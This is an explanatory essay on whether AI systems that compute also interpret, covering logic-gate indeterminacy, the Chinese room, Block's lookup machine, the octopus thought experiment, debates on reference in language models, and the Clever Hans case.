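# Computation and interpretation in AI systems: what predictive accuracy shows about semantic competence

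## What it means to compute on an input and to interpret it

A system computes on an input when the input causes rule-governed changes in its physical states that an investigator can map onto the steps of a function or an algorithm. A pocket calculator computes when key presses change its circuits in ways that match the steps of a sum. A system interprets an input when it takes the input to be about something, as a customer takes a bank statement to be about money. Every AI system computes, but philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether any AI system interprets. Much of the evidence they argue over concerns how well systems perform.

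Behind the argument lies a short inference:

1. The system performs well on its inputs.
2. Performing that well requires grasping what the inputs mean.
3. So the system grasps what its inputs mean.

If a system performs well, and performing well requires a grasp of meaning, then the system grasps meaning. This inference is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Tests can settle whether a system performs well, but the claim that good performance requires a grasp of meaning is much harder to test, because it covers every possible system, including ones nobody has built. A single system that performs well and grasps nothing would refute the claim, so its defenders have to show that methods which bypass meaning, such as memorising answers, eventually fail. They hope to establish semantic competence, which is the ability to use signs in ways that depend on what they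 mean, in new tasks as well as practised ones.

Treating performance as evidence of mind goes back at least to Alan Turing. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle describes a research programme that grew out of Turing's 1950 paper. Its followers would first build a computer that matches human performance, and so passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from person by conversation. Psychologists would then look for evidence that the computer and people use the same internal processes. Searle rejects the programme, but its second step shows that even people who thought of the mind as a program wanted more evidence than matching performance.

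### Prediction, compression and control

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, predicts how a text continues by assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Researchers score these predictions on text that was not in the model's training data. The argument for treating a good score as evidence of understanding is that what people write depends partly on how the world works. People write about boiling kettles because kettles boil, so a system that had learned how kettles behave should predict such sentences better than one that had only counted word pairs.

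Compression means storing data in fewer bits, and lossless compression allows the original to be recovered exactly. Random data will not shrink on average, so a compressor succeeds by exploiting regularities. Compression is therefore closely related to prediction. If a predictor gives a symbol probability *p*, a good coding scheme can store that symbol in about log₂(1/*p*) bits. That is one bit when *p* is 1/2 and ten bits when *p* is 1/1024. A small compressed file therefore suggests that the predictor gave high probabilities to the symbols that occurred.

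Control means keeping something in a desired state or bringing it there. *When does a control system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2026) describes a control system as a "plant" that has to stay within limits and a controller that keeps it there, as a thermostat does for a heated room. Because the controller acts on the plant, responding badly changes the situation it must respond to next. Sustained success therefore suggests that the controller's responses fit the plant.

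### One gate, two functions

A single electronic component can show the difference between computing and meaning. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate with two input wires and one output wire. Each wire carries either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. To say which logical function the gate computes, an engineer has to decide which voltage counts as 1 and which as 0. The table shows the gate's physical behaviour on the left and the truth tables for the two possible choices on the right.

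| Input voltages | Output voltage | AND (high = 1, low = 0) | OR (high = 0, low = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Suppose a logic gate's output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high counts as 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high counts as 0, the same gate computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Changing the labels doesn't change the circuit. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) use the title phrase for such cases, where a fixed physical system potentially computes several functions and no fact of the matter settles which.

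The freedom to choose labels has limits. AND and OR are duals, meaning that swapping every 1 and 0 in one table produces the other. NOT, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, is its own dual, so swapping the labels gives NOT again. Fresco and colleagues note that the same is true of any circuit built only from self-dual parts. The engineer also cannot choose the voltages, because a description of what the gate physically does is a scientific hypothesis that a voltmeter can refute. The gate could not be read as "exclusive or" either, since that function gives 1 in two rows and 0 in two, while this gate gives one output in three rows and the other in the fourth.

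The gate matters to the disputed inference because it gives the right output for every input it can receive, yet its record does not show whether it computes AND or OR. The record shows even less about what the inputs and outputs represent, because the same voltages could stand for two closed lift doors or two votes in favour.

Richer behaviour does not guarantee fewer possible readings, though a defender of machine understanding can fairly reply that four rows are a small record and that a richer one should rule out more readings. In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, Wolpert and Korbel (2025) give a proof sketch that many physical systems support infinitely many computational readings, depending on how an investigator decodes their states. They start with a system that can run any program and, for each program, select only the states that encode it. Each reading therefore covers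 a different part of the system's behaviour, whereas both readings of the gate cover everything it does. This makes the result more a warning about the choice of decoding than a reply to the defender.

### What fixes the function

Searle concludes that an observer assigns computational states to a physical system. A computer contains no 0s and 1s, only physical conditions that people treat as 0s and 1s. In his words, "Computational states are not discovered within the physics, they are assigned to the physics." He even claims that, on the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him is running the WordStar word processor, because some pattern of molecular movement in it has the same form as the program.

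Most of the later literature tries to avoid the conclusion that even a wall computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun. If its successive temperatures are labelled 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock seems to implement a device that alternates between two states. But the sun drives the changes, and in the evening the same starting temperature would be followed by a different one. The rock is therefore excluded if computation requires each state to cause the next, or requires the pattern to hold under other conditions. Searle grants that a tighter definition can probably exclude such cases, but says that the deeper problem remains. The gate partly supports him, because its inputs reliably cause its outputs under both labellings, so the requirement that excludes the rock doesn't settle whether the gate computes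 AND or OR.

Another answer is that the structure of the device fixes what it computes and the logical label is an extra. *Individuation Without Representation* (Dewhurst, 2016) compares a gate like the one in the table with its mirror image, whose output is high when either input is high. Either could serve as an AND gate under a suitable labelling. If both are in one machine, anyone can still tell them apart by their voltages, and Dewhurst thinks a theory of computation needs no other way to identify them. Fresco and colleagues object that on this view an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one do not compute the same function, and neither do two electrical gates that run on different voltage ranges. Dewhurst admits that, taken to its limit, the argument may imply that no two physical systems are computationally equivalent.

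Dewhurst also has to answer a harder case from the philosopher Oron Shagrir. Suppose a gate distinguishes three voltage bands, and its output is in the top band when both inputs are, in the bottom band when both inputs are, and in the middle band otherwise. The top band always counts as 1 and the bottom as 0, but the gate computes AND if the middle band counts as 0 and OR if it counts as 1. Dewhurst replies that the full three-band description already identifies the device, and that both groupings discard information.

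In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir looks instead to the gate's role in a larger system, where it connects touch sensors on a robot's gripper to the robot's arm. He uses the mirror-image gate, but the same reasoning applies to the gate in the table. If high voltage stands for pressure on one side of the gripper, a high output stands for pressure on both sides, and AND explains when the arm moves. If low voltage stands for pressure, a low output stands for pressure on at least one side, and OR explains when the arm moves. He argues that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes.

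The philosopher Frances Egan, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, accepts that the two set-ups behave differently but denies that meaning explains the difference. She holds that the differences are causal and depend on which voltages reach the gate and what it then does. She calls talk of representing pressure a gloss on those facts. Her reply has force, since an engineer could describe both robots completely without the word "represents". But it leaves open Shagrir's question of why one logical description explains the arm's movement better than the other. And if content determines which description is better, it matters whose content it is, because the person who connected the robot's sensors chose which voltage would go with pressure.

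Some philosophers do not look for a single answer to what a device computes. Curtis-Trudel holds that a device has one computational identity relative to a fixed labelling scheme, and Fresco and colleagues see no problem to solve, since a brain might even save resources by putting one circuit to several uses. The choice of account does affect whether calling something a computer already grants it meaning of some kind. It does for Shagrir, who counts laptops and nervous systems as computers in *The Nature of Physical Computation* because they have semantic properties. Piccinini, a leading defender of the view that computers are a special kind of mechanism, separates what a device computes from what it represents. The definition of computation used here follows him on that point, because building meaning into the definition would settle part of the dispute in advance.

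### Three senses of interpretation

The phrase "grasping what an input means" is as ambiguous as "computing". One person may say that a system grasps what an input means in a weak sense, and another may deny that it does in a strong sense, without the two disagreeing. This report therefore uses its own division of interpretation into tracking, content and significance, which is not standard in the literature.

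A car's satellite navigation device shows the difference between tracking, content and significance. A system tracks when its internal states mirror the structure of what its inputs are about and it uses those states. The device tracks the roads because junctions that adjoin on the ground also adjoin in its stored map, and it uses those relations to choose a route. Now suppose a flood has carried away a bridge and the device still sends the driver across it. The driver says the map is wrong. A system has content if its states can be right or wrong about something, whether or not an observer reads them that way. The device therefore has content if the map is wrong regardless of what anyone takes it to stand for, but not if the map is wrong only because people use it as a map of roads. An input has significance for a system if what it indicates is good or bad for the system by the system's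 own standard. Driving into the river would be a disaster for the driver by the driver's own standard, but the device lacks significance because it has no stake in what happens.

Showing that a system tracks the world calls for evidence from inside the system. An investigator looks for internal states whose relations match those in the world, then alters one and checks whether behaviour changes accordingly. In a route planner, for example, changing a stored road should change the route. Accurate output alone is weaker evidence, because a list of memorised routes would produce it too.

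An account of content must explain error, and reliable correlation alone does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes "natural meaning", which a signal has when it correlates with the state of a source, from semantic content in the ordinary sense. If a state merely correlates with both flies and pellets, its response to a pellet is not an error. The response counts as an error, rather than as the effect of an unusual cause, only if something makes the state about flies in particular. Philosophers disagree on whether any such fact exists. Instrumentalists hold that ascribing content is only a useful way to predict and explain. Realists think content is a real property of the states, and the naturalists among them try to derive it from facts that do not already involve meaning.

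To show that an input has significance for a system, we need evidence of where the standard for success came from and what happens to the system when it fails to meet that standard. One candidate for the standard is viability, a system's ability to stay within the conditions it needs to continue existing. A high score on a target that a designer chose shows that the system meets the designer's standard, but we need further evidence to show that the standard is also the system's own.

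### Meaning on loan, and the separate question of consciousness

A state has derived meaning if it means something only because someone assigns it that meaning, as with marks on paper. An example from Cummins's *Interpretational Semantics* shows that a symbol's derived meaning can differ from its role in a machine. If someone scrambles the wires to an adding machine's display, a shape like "5" still means five by convention to anyone looking at it, but it may now play the part of another number within the machine. An investigator can find out which number by looking for an interpretation under which the machine's transitions from key presses to displays match addition. That match is a fact about the machine and doesn't depend on how its keys are labeled.

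The adding machine's behaviour does not establish that it has meaning in its own right, since two interpretations can fit a device's behaviour equally well, as they do with the gate. Cummins does not claim that the machine has such meaning. He says it has "s-representation", or representation by simulation, which corresponds to what is here called tracking, and he distinguishes this from the aboutness of thoughts. If a model fits two systems, he thinks it is a misunderstanding to ask which one it *really* represents.

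Derived meaning is easy to find in AI systems. The designers of a language model decide which number stands for which piece of text, just as, in Wolpert and Korbel's account, the builders of any computer choose how to decode its states. But nobody specifies a decoding for the states between input and output, which form during training. An investigator has to infer one or impose one, much as Wolpert and Korbel describe for brains and cells. The meaning that designers give to the words does not show whether the states in between have any meaning of their own.

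Another argument is that content would be causally irrelevant even if it were present, because a logic gate responds only to voltage and not to what the voltage stands for. *From computational indeterminacy to the causal relevance of mental content* (2026) rejects this inference, arguing that content can make a causal difference even when computation is insensitive to it. If that is right, a sceptic cannot dismiss machine content merely by pointing out that the hardware runs on voltages.

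Whether a system computes or interprets is a separate question from whether it is conscious. Searle notes that a person and a computer can do long division by the same algorithm, though only the person does it consciously. The theory of computation that Horsman and colleagues use requires an entity for which a computation is done, but that entity need not be human or conscious, and in their earlier work it is a bacterium. Even the heated room can meet this requirement as the thermostat's user, so meeting it does not amount to having content or significance. Some philosophers may still hold that things have meaning only to conscious beings, but they would need to argue for that, since none of the three definitions mentions experience.

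## The Chinese room and the octopus: conversation without understanding?

Before engineers had built a system that performs well but understands nothing, philosophers had imagined one. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese without knowing any Chinese. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that joins a conversation between two people without understanding what they are saying. Programs that converse fluently now exist, so we can check some of what these thought experiments assumed.

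### The man in the room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, starts from a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the program answers that he didn't. The story leaves this unstated, but the program stores information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle calls strong AI held that such a program literally understands the story. Searle tests the idea by imagining that he does the program's job himself:

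1. He sits locked in a room. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch, with rules in English for matching characters in one to characters in the other by their shapes.
2. They give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which shapes to hand back in response to which.
3. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call what he hands back answers.
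4. The rules become so good, and he becomes so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
5. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

Searle concludes that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding. He reaches this conclusion from the man's ignorance by assuming that if running the program were enough to produce understanding, it would produce understanding in the man who runs it. The argument depends mainly on this premise, which also extends it to programs that nobody has written yet, since a person could follow any set of formal rules using only the shapes of the symbols. Searle says the symbols in a computer have "only a syntax but no semantics". In his view, any meaning they seem to have is derived from the people who write the program and read its output.

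Searle accepts that machines can think, since he says that brains are machines and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his target is functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of its causal role, not the material that plays that role.

The systems reply is the most direct challenge to Searle's premise. Its defenders say that the whole system understands Chinese, and that the man is only one part of it, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, so Searle thinks that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either.

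That last step doesn't follow. A laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the imitated console's memory can be full while the laptop's is nearly empty. In *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport suggests that a mind, like the imitated console, may be a virtual machine, which exists because another machine runs it, and that either a brain or an AI computer could run it. If he is right, the man might be running a second mind whose thoughts he cannot report.

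Searle anticipated a version of this objection. He says that the man's English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But this is how things look to the man, and the two sides disagree about whether the Chinese subsystem knows more. Searle has a stronger point when he asks why anyone should believe in the second mind. The only evidence for it is that the system gives the right answers, and the dispute is over whether right answers are enough. The systems reply therefore shows that Searle's argument is not a proof, but it gives no positive reason to think that anything in the room understands Chinese.

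According to the robot reply, a computer would understand if it sat inside a robot, took input from a television camera and moved the robot's arms and legs. Searle first points out that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and still doesn't understand any of the symbols.

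Here too, the robot may understand something that the man doesn't. If a certain symbol arrives only when a hamburger is in the camera's view, that symbol is causally linked to hamburgers, whether or not the man knows it. But a causal link isn't enough to give the symbol content, and the robot reply includes no account of what would make the same symbol a mistake when the camera is pointed at a rubber hamburger.

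### The machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block described a much simpler machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Suppose a Turing test lasts one hour. Two parties can type only finitely many strings of characters in an hour, so programmers with unlimited time could list them all and keep those in which the machine's side of the conversation makes sense. When the judge types an opening line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the three lines so far, and so on until the hour is up.

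The machine would give a sensible reply to whatever the judge typed. Yet Block thinks it would be about as intelligent as a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. His argument rests on the premise that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how it is produced. Someone who defines intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly can reject this premise, but then has to call the machine intelligent.

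The table would be too large to build. A 1,000-character conversation typed on a 30-key keyboard could be any of 30¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block is attacking a definition, so he needs only a possible counterexample, but the size of the table matters for actual machines. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers could store only a tiny fraction of those strings. When it replies sensibly to a conversation that nobody has had before, it can't be looking the conversation up, so it must be using regularities of some kind, which might be in how people string words together or in the things they write about.

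Searle thinks that no formal method is enough for understanding. People often confuse his argument with Block's, but he says explicitly that he is not making the point that two machines can give the same answers by different formal methods. He considers a program that simulates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, and responds by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The pipes copy the formal structure of the speaker's brain, and Searle still finds no understanding in them. Evidence that a language model is not a lookup table therefore counters a doubt based on Block's machine but does not affect Searle's argument.

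### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a paper on natural language understanding, Bender and Koller ask whether a system can learn meaning from form alone, such as marks on a page or signals on a wire. They define meaning as a relation between linguistic expressions and the intentions that people use them to communicate, which usually concern something outside language. A learner that observes only form sees only one side of this relation. They assume that no learner can work out a relation from one side, however much of that side it sees.

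Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He can't see the islands and knows no English, but he is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time he learns to predict B's replies accurately. He then gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

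Bender and Koller expect the octopus's success to depend on the subject. He can manage small talk about the sunset. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, he can get by with a compliment like those B used to send, but only because A reads a meaning into it. Then a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. They say the octopus would fail here, having never connected the words "stick" or "bear" with anything.

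In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and got back nothing that would help against a bear. They also had the model complete "Three plus five equals". They concluded from its answers that it could not do the sum, and argued that no model trained purely on text could.

Bender and Koller's arithmetic prediction failed within the year. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that GPT-3, which had learned from text alone, got every two-digit addition in their test right after seeing some worked examples. GPT-3 could have memorised the sums, since there are only about 10,000, so the result doesn't show that it grasped addition. The prediction about the bear has failed too, since today's chatbots give usable advice in reply to A's message. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, treats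 a computer that people can talk to and that solves their problems as a goal already reached, though he adds that its answers are not trustworthy. Many current chatbots have also learned from images and from people's ratings of their replies, so a defender of the octopus argument can fairly say that their success is weaker evidence about learning from text alone than GPT-3's.

Bender and Koller were wrong about where a text-trained system would break down. That error doesn't refute their premise that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, but the premise has lost its best evidence. They had considered whether an octopus with enough text could keep passing as a person without learning any meaning. They replied that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Language models handle new messages without having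 memorised them all, so either they have learned something about meaning or there is a third option between memorising and understanding.

In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (2024), the philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus defends a third option. She argues that a system understands language only if the meanings of its internal states help to explain what it does, and she thinks there is a better explanation of what language models do. Where a word occurs in text correlates strongly with what it means, so a model that has learned where words occur will produce text that looks meaningful. On her account, the model relies on the understanding of the people who wrote the text. This fits the bear case well, because a chatbot's training text includes advice from people who knew about bears, whereas the octopus had only two islanders to learn from.

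Titus's criterion is easier to meet than Searle's. She allows that only formal properties may ultimately drive the machine, as long as meaning is part of the best explanation of what the machine does. That makes the question partly empirical, and Titus thinks that altering a model's internal states, as in a test for tracking, is a promising way to study it. But she did not consider the results for BERT, an earlier language model, strong evidence of understanding. She is doubtful mainly because training rewards these models for predicting which words occur. This reason is weaker than it looks, since a system can learn to represent the causes of a pattern as a means of predicting it.

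### Meaning from relations between concepts

Language-processing researchers are also divided on this question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

One way to defend that half is to deny that meaning depends on contact with objects. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept gets its meaning largely from its role, or how it relates to other concepts. Nobody has perceived a prime number or seen justice, and people learn such concepts mostly through others. If a model's internal states are related in the right way, the model has captured an important part of meaning even if it has never encountered a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill add that investigators can't tell whether this is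 so from a model's architecture, training data or training goal, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

Rapaport's work supports them with a different argument. He argues that people have direct access only to internal representatives of things, such as the images the brain constructs from signals in the two eyes. If that is right, a person's mind also works on internal states and their relations, and the octopus is less peculiar than he seemed. But even without direct access to coconuts, A has had causal contact with them, unlike the octopus, because light from real coconuts has reached A's eyes.

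Conceptual roles also do not easily explain error. Suppose that a model's state for "kettle" has relations that fit real kettles badly. If the relations alone fix what the state means, the model may be right about some other thing that fits them better, rather than wrong about kettles. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye raise a related problem for logical words. Their example is that the pattern "and" follows in reasoning also describes an electrical gate, whose two states need not stand for truth and falsity. "Kettle" has many more relations than "and", which rules out many more readings. Even so, the relations better explain how a model could track kettles than how it could be wrong about them.

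### Meaning borrowed from other speakers

A speech community can supply the missing standard of error. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell with a student called Lucy. Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though she has never met him and her only belief about him is mistaken. Her word "Peano" refers to him because she got it from a community that uses it that way.

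Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model could refer in the same way. The words in its training text are "forms with particular histories of meaningful use", whereas the octopus argument treats them as mere form. If those histories can connect Lucy to Peano, they may be able to connect a model to him.

This is a better answer to Bender and Koller than the appeal to conceptual roles, because it treats meaning as involving things outside language and still explains how someone could get it from text. It also allows for error. But it needs a way to distinguish using a word from merely passing it along. A photocopier that copies Lucy's homework does not refer to Peano, even though the name on the copy has the same history as the name on the original.

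The philosopher Saul Kripke, whom Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote, thought the difference lies in an intention. Someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. If Kripke hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, he is not using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention must be very slight, since most speakers could not describe it, and that they know of no clear argument that language models lack it.

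### The missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye try to supply that argument. They argue that words have meanings on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions. They conclude that language models' output has no meaning.

Their case for the importance of intentions begins with Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window". She believes the thing in the window is the animal, but it is a piece of sports equipment. Everyone around her can see this and takes her to mean the equipment. Most people would still judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention settled what "bat" meant. Pronouns work similarly, as does "tall", which means one thing when said of a five-year-old and another when said of an adult. Even an unambiguous word has its meaning only by a convention that could have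 been different, and the speaker has to be following one convention rather than another. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English.

They do not require speakers to think about any of this, because intentions and beliefs can be implicit. On their account, a speaker has implicit beliefs about words when her internal states correspond to what the words are about and vary systematically with it. She has an implicit intention when such a state explains what she says. For example, Sita meant the animal because her concept of it led her to speak.

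They give several reasons why a language model has nothing of the kind:

- The model works on tokens, which are frequent sequences of characters and often not meaningful units.
- It encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers, or vector, whether the text concerns animals or cricket.
- The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing tells it that its data are language.
- Training rewards it only for predicting tokens, and it picks each token partly at random.

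Hattiangadi and Schoubye also explain why the output still seems meaningful. If an ant left a trail in the sand that happened to spell Sita's sentence, a passer-by would read it as English, but the ant would have said nothing. They call this ersatz meaning, and they agree that people can gain knowledge by reading it into a chatbot's replies.

The best answer to Hattiangadi and Schoubye is to accept their account of intentions and apply it to the machine. If an implicit intention is an internal state that corresponds to something and explains what the speaker says, then whether a language model has one depends on which states form inside it. The facts they list don't settle this. The vector for "bat" is the same in every context only when the token enters the model. Each layer then adjusts the vector based on the surrounding tokens, so by the later layers "bat" can be in one state after "cave"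 and in another after "wicket". Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that when a chatbot says that a bat is a mammal that can fly, there is no fact about what "bat" means. By their own standard, there would be such a fact if a state specific to the animal caused the model to produce the word, and investigators can look for such a state and alter it.

Their other reasons would also count against attributing beliefs and intentions to people and other animals. A nerve cell can't distinguish signals that began in an eye from signals that began in an ear, and many animals' brains were shaped by natural selection, which favors only survival and reproduction. Choosing tokens partly at random doesn't exclude an intention either, as long as the probabilities depend on the right internal states. A more serious problem is that a model sometimes gives contradictory answers to the same question, which a speaker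 with a settled belief would not normally do. But people contradict themselves too, and the inconsistency is stronger evidence that a model lacks a particular belief than that it has no beliefs at all.

This answer doesn't defeat one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments. If a community's language had the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and its texts had exactly the same statistics as ours, a model trained on those texts would end up with exactly the same internal states as one trained on English. The internal states alone therefore couldn't determine which language the model was using. Such a case may be hard to construct, because people who used "kettle" to mean *iceberg* would be unlikely to write that kettles boil. Still, some systematic reinterpretation might preserve all the statistics. That would be a problem for anyone who thinks meaning consists entirely of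 internal relations, but not for Mandelkern and Linzen. On their view, the two models would refer to different things because they got their words from different communities, just as two speakers could.

So the argument leaves a language model's words without meaning only if its internal states fail to track what the words are about, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye have not shown this. Even if the states do track it, a defender of machine content still needs the speech community, or something else outside the model, to determine what the states are about.

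### Who divides physics into symbols?

The AI researcher Alexander Lerchner raises a doubt that comes before all this, about whether a machine contains symbols in the first place. The argument in Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, runs as follows:

1. Physical processes are continuous.
2. Computation on symbols needs a finite set of distinct states.
3. Physics alone does not divide a continuous process into such states. An active agent that already has experiences, which he calls a mapmaker, has to do it.
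4. So computation on symbols is a description that depends on a mapmaker, and not a process that physics contains by itself.

He concludes that no computation can produce experience, because computation requires an experiencing agent. That conclusion is about consciousness, but his claim that a symbol exists only for an agent who has divided up the physical states bears on meaning. If this claim is true, a computer's symbols can't give it content of its own, because they depend on someone else even to be symbols.

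Searle had already argued that people assign computational states to physical systems, and whether the gate computes AND or OR depends on how people label its voltages. Lerchner goes further. He thinks that dividing a system into states requires an agent even before anyone labels them. This is the least convincing step in his argument. Engineers choose where a logic circuit's low and high voltages lie, but once built, the circuit pushes intermediate voltages towards one band or the other, whether or not anyone is watching. Cells do something similar without an engineer when they translate genetic material three units at a time, adding a particular amino acid for each triplet. Lerchner can say that "triplet" is our description, but the cell's chemistry responded differently to different triplets before there was anyone to describe it.

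In a published response, *Respectful Skepticism About Strong Impossibility Claims in The Abstraction Fallacy*, Alex Bogdan accepts that the paper is a useful warning against inferring sentience from thin evidence. But he objects that Lerchner treats having genuine concepts as if it already required conscious experience, which risks settling the question by definition. This objection is central to the question of meaning, because if an agent could sort its surroundings into kinds, correctly or incorrectly, without experiencing anything, then the mapmaker need not be conscious and might be a machine.

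Other critics argue that the mapmaker must itself be a physical process in the brain, so an artificial system could presumably carry it out. They also argue that symbols do affect the world, as when a program closes a robot's gripper. Lerchner's framework can answer both criticisms. He says his argument doesn't depend on biology, and that an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of its physical constitution, not its program. He also distinguishes what a physical vehicle causes from what its content causes, so he can grant that the voltages close the gripper but deny that their meaning plays any part. These answers rebut the charge that he thinks brains are magical, but they don't explain why dividing a process into states should require experience, which is the claim his argument most depends on.

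### Which sense of interpretation each argument denies

Searle denies that the symbols have content within the room. They are not about hamburgers for the man or, if Searle is right, for anything else there. But the room may well track what happens in restaurants. Schank's program stores the usual course of a restaurant visit and uses it to work out what happened to the hamburger, and Searle can accept this without changing his position.

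Block's machine lacks even tracking, because it stores complete conversations and has no states that mirror what they are about. Good answers therefore do not strictly require tracking. But this example gives no reason to think that a language model lacks tracking, since the model can't work by looking up whole conversations.

Bender and Koller deny content in their premise about learning, which is that the octopus cannot connect "coconut" with coconuts. Their predictions also required a denial of tracking, because an octopus whose internal states mirrored how sticks, ropes and bears behave could have given A some help without ever having seen any of them. Those predictions failed for later models, which reopens the question of tracking and means that the denial of content must be argued on other grounds. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny both content and tracking. Their denial of content depends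 on their denial of tracking, which experiments on a model's internal states could show to be false.

Lerchner denies that computation can be a source of content. He does not have to deny tracking, as long as tracking means that physical states, rather than symbols, match the world.

None of these arguments is about significance, although the octopus story includes an example of it. The bear threatens A's life, so the right answer matters to her by her own standard. The octopus wants company, and what A does with the sticks doesn't matter to him. Even if he had learned what "bear" refers to, the message would not have been about a danger to him.

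## Clever Hans and the missing images: right answers for the wrong reasons

Block's machine gives sensible replies without thinking, but nobody could ever build it. A horse in Berlin provided a similar case in real life. In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten was showing visitors his horse Hans, who could apparently read, spell, do sums, name musical notes and tell which day of the week a date fell on. Hans answered mostly by tapping a hoof. This was not an ordinary circus trick, because von Osten himself believed in the horse's abilities and other people could sometimes get answers from Hans too.

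### A horse that watched its questioner

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse in a tent in von Osten's courtyard. He compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner did not, alternating the two kinds so that tiredness or strange surroundings would affect both. To test reading, he showed Hans numeral cards that nobody else could see. To test addition, he had von Osten whisper one number in the horse's ear and whispered another himself, so only Hans could have known the sum.

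| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Find a given word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Count balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst then put large blinders on Hans. The horse answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. He wore the blinders in both sets of trials, so discomfort from them can't explain the failures.

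Pfungst watched von Osten closely and found that Hans was watching his questioner's movements. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten unknowingly jerked his head up slightly, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners did the same. Hans failed when they suppressed the movement, and anyone who made it on purpose could get him to tap any number they liked.

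### Removing what the answer should depend on

Von Osten thought Hans could hear questions he spoke only in his mind. When Pfungst neither spoke nor thought the question, the horse answered just as well.

An investigator can test whether an answer depends on some piece of information by removing that information and seeing whether accuracy falls. Hans's accuracy did not fall when the question was removed, so his right answers had never been evidence that he understood questions. The trials in the table instead kept the card or the sum and removed the cue, and accuracy fell sharply.

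If accuracy falls when information is removed, the system must be using that information somehow, but it may still not grasp what the information means. The information also has to be removed completely. Hans still got four out of 14 calendar questions right when the questioner did not know the answers, but his keeper was standing nearby and knew those dates. Hans failed once Pfungst moved to more distant dates.

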